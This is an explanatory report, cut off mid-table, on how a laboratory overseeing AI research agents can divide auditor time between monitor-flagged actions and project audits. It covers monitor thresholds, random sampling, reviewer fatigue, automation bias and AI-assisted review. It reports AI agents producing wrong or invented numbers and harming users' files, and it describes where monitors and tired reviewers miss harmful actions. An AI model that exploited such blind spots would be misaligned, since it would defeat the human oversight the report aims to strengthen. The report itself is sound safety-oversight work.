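A laboratory has to divide its auditors' hours between reviewing flagged actions and auditing whole projects. Flagged actions usually come first because an agent may be waiting for an answer, and they can use up those hours before anyone starts auditing a project.

### What it costs to review flagged actions

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, which makes 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At 10 minutes each, each day's 1,009 flags take 168 hours to review, a full day's work for 21 people. If the agents also run at weekends, the company needs about 30 reviewers who each work five days a week. The example laboratory's auditors have only 120 hours a week in total.

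Only one flag in 112 is real, and people struggle to stay attentive when nearly every alarm is false. The monitor still saves a lot of work, because if the reviewers looked at 1,009 random actions a day instead, they would find a harmful one about once every ten days.

The company can save time by raising the threshold for flagging an action. How much it saves depends on the monitor, so the figures for the medium and high thresholds are invented.

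| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Review time a day | Reviewers | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1,000 | 168 hours | 21 | 1 |
| Medium | 7 | 200 | 35 hours | 4.3 | 3 |
| High | 5 | 50 | 9 hours | 1.1 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from low to medium saves 134 hours a day but lets two more harmful actions through. Raising it from medium to high also lets two more through, but saves only 25 hours. The low threshold takes an average of 19 hours per harmful action caught, but catching the two that the medium threshold would miss takes an extra 67 hours each.

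Whether 67 hours is too much depends on the harm. Spending that long may be easily justified to stop an agent from deleting a year of training data, but excessive to stop it from reading a file it shouldn't. A company can therefore set a low threshold for actions it can't undo and a higher one for everything else.

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise only 80%, the low threshold stops about seven harmful actions a day, no more than the medium threshold would with perfect reviewers. Improving the reviewers' judgement could therefore stop as many harmful actions as adding 134 hours of reviewing a day.

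Random checks are a poor way to find the harmful actions that the monitor misses. At the low threshold, the monitor leaves about 99,000 actions a day unflagged, and one of them is harmful. Checking 500 of them at random each day would take 83 hours of auditing and would find a harmful action about once every 200 days.

### How many random audits it takes to find a flaw

Serious flaws in research projects are probably much more common than harmful actions, so random audits are more likely to find them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites work by Beel and colleagues in which five of 12 experiments run by an AI system failed, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. If 5 in 12 of a laboratory's projects were flawed, five random audits would include at least one flawed project 93% of the time. A better system will have fewer flaws, so finding one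 will take more audits.

Let p be the share of projects with a serious flaw. A project picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n random projects are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability D of finding at least one flaw is therefore

D = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed:

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

If 5% of projects are flawed and the laboratory wants a 90% chance of finding at least one flawed project, it needs to audit 45 projects. This is ln(0.10) / ln(0.95) = 44.9, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

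Bodkin and colleagues calculated the perfect-auditor figures for flaw rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. Their "flaw" is a team that doesn't understand its own work, but the arithmetic is the same. The other figures extend their calculation.

| Share of projects flawed | Audits for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% | For 90%, if auditors catch half the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
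| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 45 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 91 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 228 | 230 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 | 460 |

The last column accounts for flaws that auditors miss. If auditors catch a share s of flaws, a random audit exposes a flaw with probability ps, which replaces p in the formula. With 5% of projects flawed and a catch rate of 50%, ps is 2.5% and the laboratory needs 91 audits instead of 45. With a catch rate of 30%, close to the result of the BMJ trial, it needs 153.

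An auditor has to report flaws as well as catch them, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) models these as separate steps. It assumes, without measuring, that the least independent auditors report 60% of the flaws they catch and the most independent report all of them, and it gives no credit to a team that audits itself. If these assumptions are roughly right, the least independent auditors would report only about 30% of all flaws even when they catch half.

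A random sample of audits that finds no flaws doesn't show that there are none. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) uses the same formula to decide how many times to run an AI research agent before concluding that it rarely produces a given outcome. It planned 96 runs, enough to rule out a rate of 5% with 99% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 38% chance that none of the 96 runs produced the outcome. After 65 random audits with no findings, a laboratory could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.5% of its projects are flawed. If its auditors catch only half the flaws, that limit rises to 9%.

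### Spending 15 audits a week

Suppose the example laboratory spends 10 of its 15 weekly audits on the highest-stakes projects and 5 on projects drawn at random from the other 140. The near-duplicates filter belongs in the first group because it would change the training data for the laboratory's next large model. A change to a scoring program that dozens of projects use belongs there too. A small test that nobody plans to act on can go in the random pool.

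Over a 13-week quarter, the laboratory does 65 random audits. If 5% of the projects in the pool are flawed, the chance of finding at least one flaw is 96% if auditors catch every flaw and 81% if they catch half.

The chance of catching any particular flawed project is far lower, about 1.8%, because the laboratory audits five of 140 projects (3.6%) and finds the flaw in half of the flawed projects it audits. Of the 1,820 projects that pass through the pool in a quarter, 91 are flawed. Random audits catch one or two of them and miss about 89. A laboratory can therefore use random sampling to learn that it has a problem, but can't rely on it to stop a single rare failure. If one bad project could ruin the next model, someone has to choose that project for audit deliberately.

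Even then, a single audit misses half the flaws. If auditors' misses were independent, four separate audits of the same project would catch a flaw 94% of the time and take 32 hours of work. In practice the later audits would probably add less, because a flaw that one auditor misses is likely to be hard for the next one too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* measures a second reviewer's value by the share of the first one's misses that the second catches. If two reviewers each miss half the flaws and their misses are independent, 25% of the flaws get past both, and the second reviewer catches half of what the first missed. If 40% get past both, the second catches only a fifth.

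The next table shows alternatives to the split of ten and five, again assuming that 5% of projects are flawed and the catch rate is 50%.

| High-stakes audits a week | Random audits a quarter | Chance that the random audits expose a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 65 | 81% |
| 5 | 130 | 96% |
| 0 | 195 | 99% |

The first 65 random audits are far more useful than the next 65. Replacing five more high-stakes audits a week with random ones would raise the chance of detection by only 15 percentage points, and would expose the laboratory to flaws in work it is about to use. With no random audits, the laboratory would learn nothing about the 135 projects it never examines.

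### Choosing by risk or by chance

Regulators also have to choose what to inspect, and most of the evidence shows that their inspections do more good when the inspector has a reason to visit a site. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at a group of Indian factories and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Although the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted most, the inspections it chose found more extreme polluters than the random ones did. Simulations suggested that the regulator's choices also cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

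Workplace safety inspections give a similar result. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a US programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where an inspection would make the most difference. It normally favoured workplaces with bad records, but as the researchers explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), a bad record doesn't show that a workplace is dangerous now. The random inspections helped to reveal this because they covered workplaces the regulator might otherwise have ignored.

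These studies measured how inspections changed the behaviour of the people inspected. An audit of a finished project mainly has to find existing flaws, so the monitoring of medical research is a closer comparison. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) compared 42 cancer-trial sites that had shown warning signs, such as departures from the protocol, with 42 similar sites that had shown few or none. Monitors visited both groups and recorded previously unknown problems.

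| At least one new problem | Sites with warning signs | Matched sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 88% | 81% |
| Major or critical, apart from failures to renew patients' consent | 86% | 60% |
| Critical | 36% | 19% |

The first difference, which was the study's main outcome, could easily be due to chance. The second was statistically significant in an analysis the researchers had planned in advance. The third was of borderline significance. Only three of the individual warning signs had even a modest link to what the monitors found: slow answers to questions about data, departures from the protocol, and a general concern about the site.

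Warning signs can't separate good trial sites from bad ones very well if nearly every site has a "major" problem. None of these problems cast serious doubt on a trial's results. A laboratory would have the same difficulty if it counted every project with any fault as flawed, so it should test whether its warning signs predict faults that change a project's conclusion.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that good warning signs matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose 1% of all projects are flawed, but the rate is 6% among the tenth that nobody reviewed while the work was under way. Assuming perfect auditors, a 90% chance of finding at least one flawed project would take 38 random audits within that tenth, compared with 230 across all projects. However, 40% of the flawed projects would be outside that tenth, so audits limited to it would miss them.

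### Learning the overall rate of flaws

Choosing what to audit by risk makes it hard to know how common flaws are. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American accounting firms' audits of public companies, faces this problem. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) says that staff examined parts of more than 800 audits in 2024, choosing some for their risk and some by other methods, including random selection, so that firms couldn't predict which audits would be examined.

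Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that luck explains the last drop at 1 in 14,000. A large sample can rule out luck, but it can't show whether the firms improved or the inspectors changed their methods or became more lenient. Because the inspectors chose most of these audits for their risk, none of the percentages describes the firms' work as a whole.

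The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns because they look suspicious and about 15,000 others a year at random, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). The random audits check a return almost line by line, while the others concentrate on specific issues. The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to build the scores it uses to pick out suspicious returns. The main drawback of random audits is that they burden many people who have done nothing wrong.

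Henderson and colleagues used data from the random audits to test ways of combining random and targeted selection. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave a badly biased estimate of total underpayment. Adding even a few random choices greatly reduced the bias. They also proposed a method that gives every return a known chance of selection, with higher chances for riskier returns, and then corrects the estimate for those chances. This removes the bias, but the estimate varies more from one sample to the next.

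A laboratory can do something similar with a stratified sample, sorting projects into groups and picking some at random from each group. Suppose the 140 lower-stakes projects include 40 risky ones, whose code nobody reviewed, and 100 routine ones. Each week the laboratory audits three risky projects and two routine ones.

| Over one quarter | Projects | Audits | Flaws found | Estimated flawed projects |
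|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 520 | 39 | 6 | 80 |
| Routine | 1,300 | 26 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 1,820 | 65 | 7 | 130 |

Auditors found flaws in 7 of 65 projects, or 10.8%, but that overstates the overall rate because they audited a larger share of risky projects than of routine ones. Scaling up the two groups separately gives an estimate of 130 flawed projects out of 1,820, or 7.1%. This still counts only flaws that the auditors caught. The estimate for routine projects also rests on a single finding, so one more or one fewer would change it by 50 projects.

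Estimates from so few audits are rough in any case. If a simple random sample of 65 projects turned up six flaws, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 19%. US government guidelines from 2018, which Henderson and colleagues cite, asked agencies to estimate their rates of improper payments to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. Meeting that standard at a flaw rate of around 10% would take the example laboratory about 385 random audits, or nearly six quarters. From one quarter to the next, the laboratory can detect only large changes in its flaw rate.

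Bodkin and colleagues recommend reporting random and risk-based audits separately. Otherwise, a laboratory that got better at choosing suspicious projects to audit would seem to be producing worse research.

### Keeping the selection honest

Risk scores need regular updates. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the IRS hadn't updated some of its scores since 2001. The IRS mainly judged the scoring system by how many audits led to no change in the tax owed, a measure that shows whether a return had an error but not how large it was. A laboratory that replaces its AI model every few months would have to check its warning signs much more often. It should also record how much damage each flaw could have done.

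Random draws can also be manipulated, because a person who controls the seed number can keep trying new ones until the draw leaves out an awkward case. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, found that the agency had used computer programs to draw its original random samples, but that nobody had independently chosen the seeds before it drew smaller samples from them. The example laboratory could prevent this manipulation by fixing the week's list of projects before someone from outside the research teams supplies the seed.

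Auditors also shouldn't be able to drop a project after drawing it at random. In the scheme that Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors may decide from a project's files that it doesn't need a full audit, unless they drew it at random. Without that rule, they could skip projects that looked sound or tedious, and the sample would no longer be random.

Even a random sample can't reveal flaws that the audit isn't designed to find. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* reports that the random tax audits of 2006 to 2013 failed to detect sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. When auditors found income from such a business, they audited the business itself in fewer than 5% of cases, according to Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*. As a result, estimates of evasion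 by the richest Americans were too low. If the example laboratory's auditors never open the scoring program that 40 projects share, sampling more of those projects won't help them find flaws in it.

### When copies of one model did all the work

The sampling formula treats flaws as independent, but copies of a single AI model may have run all 150 of the example laboratory's projects. If one copy tends to make a particular mistake, the others probably do too. Agent Laboratory, for example, usually chose the first four datasets on a list, whatever they were.

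A random sample of existing projects is as likely to include a flawed one when the flaws share a cause as when they arose separately. If 91 of the 1,820 projects in a quarter are flawed, 65 random audits will include at least one of them about 96% of the time, whether the cause was 91 separate accidents or one faulty script. Finding a shared flaw is more useful, because an auditor who traces it to the script can search for every project that used the script and perhaps find all 91, while finding a separate accident fixes only one project.

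When environmental inspectors in Texas find violations at one plant, they can pay closer attention to other plants with the same owner. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 plants and simulated a larger inspection budget. Compared with spending the extra money on untargeted inspections, targeting plants with bad records reduced the estimated social cost of pollution by 55%, and targeting owners with bad records reduced it by 76%.

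But only about 9 percentage points of that 76% came from inspectors knowing where to look next. The rest came from owners behaving better because a violation at one plant would bring inspectors to all their plants. Copies of an AI model may not respond to that threat, although the people who run them might. A laboratory that follows up shared flaws should expect the smaller benefit unless it also holds teams responsible for those flaws.

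A flaw that recurs across projects is harder to detect when auditors have the same blind spots. The 81% chance of detection assumes that an auditor who misses a flaw in one project may still catch it in the next. Suppose instead that auditors always catch half of all types of flaw and never catch the other half. If every flawed project this quarter has the same type of flaw, the chance of finding it falls to 48%, and more audits can't raise it above 50%. Using auditors with different backgrounds and methods would help more than having the same people do more audits.

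Choosing projects for convenience can also weaken the sample. Auditing five projects from one team saves time because the auditors only have to learn one set of code. But if each team's projects are either all flawed or all sound, five audits of the same team reveal no more than one. The laboratory's 65 audits in a quarter would then be only as informative as 13, and its chance of finding a flaw that affects 5% of teams would be 49%, even if the auditors never missed a flaw.

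Finally, a good record for one model may be weak evidence about the next. If the example laboratory switches models halfway through a quarter, it might have only 30 random audits of the new model's work after six weeks. With 5% of projects flawed and a 50% catch rate, those audits have a 53% chance of finding a flaw. Making all 15 weekly audits random for those six weeks would raise the chance to 90%, but most of the high-stakes projects would go unaudited. The laboratory could avoid that by delaying decisions based on the new model's work until it has done more audits.

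## Keeping reviewers attentive

A well-qualified auditor can miss faults that they would find under better conditions. Attention falls during a long session, and people miss more faults when faults are rare. They also learn to ignore alarms after repeated false ones, and they tend to accept a machine's verdict. It helps to know which of these is the cause, because a break may refresh a tired reviewer but doesn't change how rare faults are.

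### Long sessions

The most relevant measurement of declining attention comes from a test of Claude Code, a coding agent that asks for permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

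The testers may have been less careful than people at work. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose. Those who got through more than 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, so time may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with its own automatic check.

If the reviewers in the earlier example did as badly as these testers, they would together spend 168 hours a day judging flags and stop about one of the nine harmful actions flagged. They should do better, because they have ten minutes for each flag and judging flags is their job, though the basic task is the same.

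Project audits are probably less vulnerable to lapses in attention. In most laboratory studies of declining attention, people watch for signals that appear only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical scan stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Code and logs also remain available, so an auditor whose concentration lapsed can reread a file. The work is also more varied than judging one flag after another.

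### Rare faults

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in artificial baggage scans. When half the scans contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts are affected too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in one session, so half the scans they saw showed cancer. The hospital's radiologists had missed a much higher share of these cancers in everyday work, where cancer is rare, than the six did.

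Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and blame wandering attention. Hasty answers should be a small problem in audits, because an auditor takes hours to reach a verdict and can go back and change it, but anyone's mind can wander during a long task.

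People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So an auditor who often finds untuned baselines may still overlook a kind of fault that turns up once a year.

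These results apply most directly to flagged actions, of which only one in 112 was real in the earlier example. Serious faults in projects are more common, at 5% to 20% in the examples so far, but untrained people in laboratory searches can still miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Spotting an object in a picture takes seconds and little reasoning, so these miss rates are not reliable estimates for an audit.

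### False alarms and permission requests

Permission requests are like alarms that are nearly always false. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they gave plans more thought. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, while they have little reason to reject a request to list files.

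People also turn permission checks off, which is better evidence of alarm fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched them off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience.

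OpenAI's published approval rate of about 99% is for an AI reviewer that decides in the user's place. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who describe that system in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say that fatigue, lack of expertise or both lead users to approve commands they don't fully understand. They also found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python". A Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere, so approving them all in advance removes most of the protection.

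*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems between AI agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for permission didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some cases had both problems. The reports don't measure how often such problems occur, because people seldom file a report when nothing has gone wrong.

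People who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily look closely at its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the result gives little reason to expect that warning reviewers about the dangers will be enough to keep them attentive.

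In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. These accounts mix fatigue from false alarms with ordinary haste, and the figures above don't separate the two. A laboratory that uses people to judge flagged actions should expect both. Project auditors face alarms only if they use an AI checker. The checker tested by Luo and colleagues raised a false alarm on three in ten sound projects, a rate that could lead auditors to skim its reports.

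### Deferring to a machine

The classic evidence of deference comes from flight simulators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a set of instruments and gave some of the students a computer that announced problems. The instruments were always right, but the computer sometimes failed to announce a problem. Students with the computer missed 41% of these unannounced problems, compared with 3% for students without it.

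An auditor of AI-run research sees many machine verdicts, such as passed tests, a clean report from an AI reviewer and the agent's own summary. Any of them could mislead the auditor as the silent computer misled the students. The students had only just learned their task, so experienced auditors may be harder to mislead. It would still be sensible to have auditors record their own verdict before they open the AI reviewer's.

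### Reviewing agents' code for months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a decline over months rather than hours. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in open-source projects, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
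| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The decline was concentrated among reviewers who had become more approving. Waits also grew longer, probably because of a growing backlog rather than slower reading.

In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. But the agents improved during 2025, so reviewers may have had good reason to approve their code more often. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so they couldn't rule this out.

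Another analysis of public projects found the opposite trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for changes written by people. Both findings can be true, because this analysis measured whether anybody reviewed a change, not how closely they reviewed it. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such results can depend on definitions. For example, agents' changes may get more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer.

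### The hardest part of the job

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who must also step in when the machine fails. But people who no longer do the routine work lose the skill they need to step in. The rest of the time, they have to watch a process in which little happens, which Bainbridge thought even a highly motivated person could do for only about half an hour. Her paper was about industrial plants and aircraft, and it did not test these claims with an experiment.

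Her description fits AI-run research well, and some evidence suggests that software development is shifting in the same way. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Half said that review had become less useful for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed.

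The survey also asked developers who had worked before AI-written code became common how reviewing had changed.

| Change since AI began writing code | More often, or agreed | Less often, or disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Feels more mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% |
| Has less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Reviews less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Feels pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
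| Meets changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Meets authors who can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Finds that review feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |

The remaining respondents reported no change. The survey showed different questions to different people, so between 242 and 322 people answered each of these. Of everyone asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 35% said at least half the time.

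Respondents also reported some improvements, which makes their complaints more believable. While 20% said that descriptions of changes lacked necessary context more often than before, 47% said this happened less often. Similarly, 24% said that authors ignored their comments more often, and 31% said less often. The interviewees described authors' responses to reviews more negatively, possibly because Newman and colleagues had chosen most of them for their heavy reviewing load.

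The company's researchers emailed 28,130 people, and only 9% gave usable answers. Overworked reviewers might have been especially keen to respond or too busy to respond, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The answers also depend on people's memories of their work before AI, and reviewers who feel drained don't necessarily miss more faults. The survey is good evidence that many reviewers at this company feel overloaded, but it can't show how much worse their reviews have become. It found no link between using AI to help with reviews and having less difficulty keeping up.

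The decline in mentoring adds to the earlier concern about how future auditors will learn to judge research.

### Limits on sessions and changes

The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test is a reason to keep sessions short, but the company didn't test whether a break would restore attention. A laboratory also can't copy the figure of 50 requests, because judging 50 flags at ten minutes each would take over eight hours.

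Spreading the work out has little downside. The example laboratory spends 30 hours a week reviewing flagged actions, which is one hour a day for each of its six auditors. They could do that hour first and spend the rest of their time on audits. The main drawback is that six people, instead of one or two, have to stay familiar with the rules for judging flags.

Making people slow down is less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments by Wolfe and others on seven ways to help people find rare targets. Forcing slower answers didn't help. Similarly, reviewers required to look at each flag for at least five minutes could spend that time without examining the flag closely.

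Limits on the size of a change have some support from reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, only 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks oversized changes, but 11% named it among the two practices that helped most. The most popular practice was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it, which 41% had used or seen and 27% put in their top two. These ratings reflect reviewers' preferences, and nobody measured whether the practices helped reviewers find more faults.

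Splitting a large code change makes each part easier to read. A size limit doesn't suit research audits, which have to cover the whole experiment.

### Rotation and second readers

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes. Their data offer some support, since approval rose as individual reviewers gained experience but hardly rose with the calendar date. But they didn't test rotation, and it wouldn't prevent attention from declining within a single session. Faults would also be just as rare for a new reviewer, and each rotation would take training time.

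They also propose a second look at any reviewer who approves many changes in a row. This would work badly for flagged actions. If one flag in 112 is real, a perfect reviewer has a 64% chance of correctly approving the next 50 in a row, so a long run of approvals is almost no evidence of inattention.

A second reader helps if the two work separately. Having two people search together was another of the seven methods that failed to improve the detection of rare targets. Breast screening often uses two readers for each scan, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cancer cases among the scans led to no more cancers being caught than using two readers did. A second reader doubles the reviewing time for a project audit, which would cut the example laboratory from 15 projects a week to seven, so using two readers makes most sense for the highest-stakes projects.

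### Planted errors

If people miss faults because faults are rare, a laboratory could plant some. The only one of the seven methods that helped was to mix in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and tell people after each answer whether they were right, but it also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a more recent study of planted targets, describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn.

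Planting flawed projects takes a lot of auditors' time. If 5% of the example laboratory's projects are flawed, its 15 audits a week include fewer than one flawed project on average. Adding three planted ones would raise the flawed share to about 21%, but would take 24 of the 120 auditor-hours. Planted flagged actions take only ten minutes each. A reviewer could spend the first hour of an eight-hour day on six practice flags, three of them harmful, and get immediate feedback on each.

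Planted errors may also sharpen attention only for the kinds of error that the laboratory plants. Players in the game found the common items but missed the rarest ones, and adding frequent targets of other kinds did not help. The planted errors should therefore vary and include kinds that auditors have never reported. Someone must also keep a list of them so that no project containing a planted error influences a real decision. The laboratory can also use the planted errors to measure how well the whole auditing programme works.

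### Personal accountability

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors*, 1996) tested students and commercial pilots on simulated flights with automated aids. People who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often than people who didn't, and made significantly fewer errors from relying on them. But conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case telling a careless pilot that he is accountable might change little.

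How auditors are held accountable probably matters too. An auditor who is blamed for every missed fault but not for false alarms has a good reason to reject sound projects. It would be fairer to hold auditors responsible for what they examined. Each could sign a short record of the files they opened, the runs they counted and the main number they traced, with the reason for their verdict. A colleague could then repeat some of those checks to see whether the auditor did them, even when the project is sound.

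## Using AI and automatic checks to save expert time

A laboratory can hand over part of an audit to AI or automatic checks. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one that leaves the most judgement to experts.

| Option | What it can save | What the expert still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and proof checkers | Repeating the same mechanical checks | Decide what to test, and whether the test matches the claim |
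| AI summaries | Finding a way around unfamiliar code | Open the files behind any point that matters |
| AI triage | Audits of sound projects | Audit the flagged projects and some of the others |
| AI first review | Much of the search for mismatches | Confirm the findings, look for what is missing and give the verdict |
| AI verdict | The whole audit | Settle conflicts and check a sample |

### Tests and proof checkers

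A test is a small program that compares what code does with what it should do. In the near-duplicates project, a test could check that the filter never deletes a document that resembles no other. A script could also check all 150 projects every night, comparing the number of jobs in the computing platform's records with the number of runs in each report. If scripts did that count, the handover check and the rerun, they would save up to 1.75 hours of an eight-hour audit, and the example laboratory could audit up to 19 projects a week instead of 15.

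Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, any misunderstanding of the task will probably appear in both.

Proof checkers are stricter. The best known, Lean, checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed logical rules, provided the proof is written in Lean's formal language. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, many of them with Lean proofs. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need about 15 years to read them all. With a Lean proof, nobody has to check the individual steps. Someone still has to read the other manuscripts, which OpenAI says could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

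Even with a Lean proof, an expert has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Suppose a theorem covers every function with a certain property, but a mistake in the property's definition means no function can have it. The proof will still pass, even though the theorem applies to no functions. Checking the statement and its definitions may still be much quicker than checking a long proof.

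Most machine learning claims can't be checked this way. The claim that removing near-duplicates improves arithmetic, for example, is about what happens when somebody trains a model, and it can't be derived from axioms. Researchers have to run the experiment and judge how far the result extends. Even when a paper contains a theorem, proving it doesn't show that the code matches the mathematics. One ICML 2026 paper analysed one loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), but its code used another.

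### Summaries and other help for a human auditor

Many software developers already use AI to help review code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of those asked about their use of AI in reviewing had used it to understand a change, and 25% to decide which parts of a change to look at first. Most said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, against 4% who said it had made them worse) and made them faster (68%, against 11% who said slower).

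But the survey didn't find that people who had used AI for review had less difficulty keeping up. If anything, they reported slightly more difficulty than people who hadn't. They may have turned to AI because they were overloaded, as did one interviewee who built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so the survey had few people to compare the users with. It's also possible that AI speeds up each review but the number of reviews grows even faster.

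A randomised trial gives firmer evidence, though from another field and older AI models. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science study. Each team tried to reproduce selected results, looked for coding errors and proposed robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result holds up). Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, code or data themselves.

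| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
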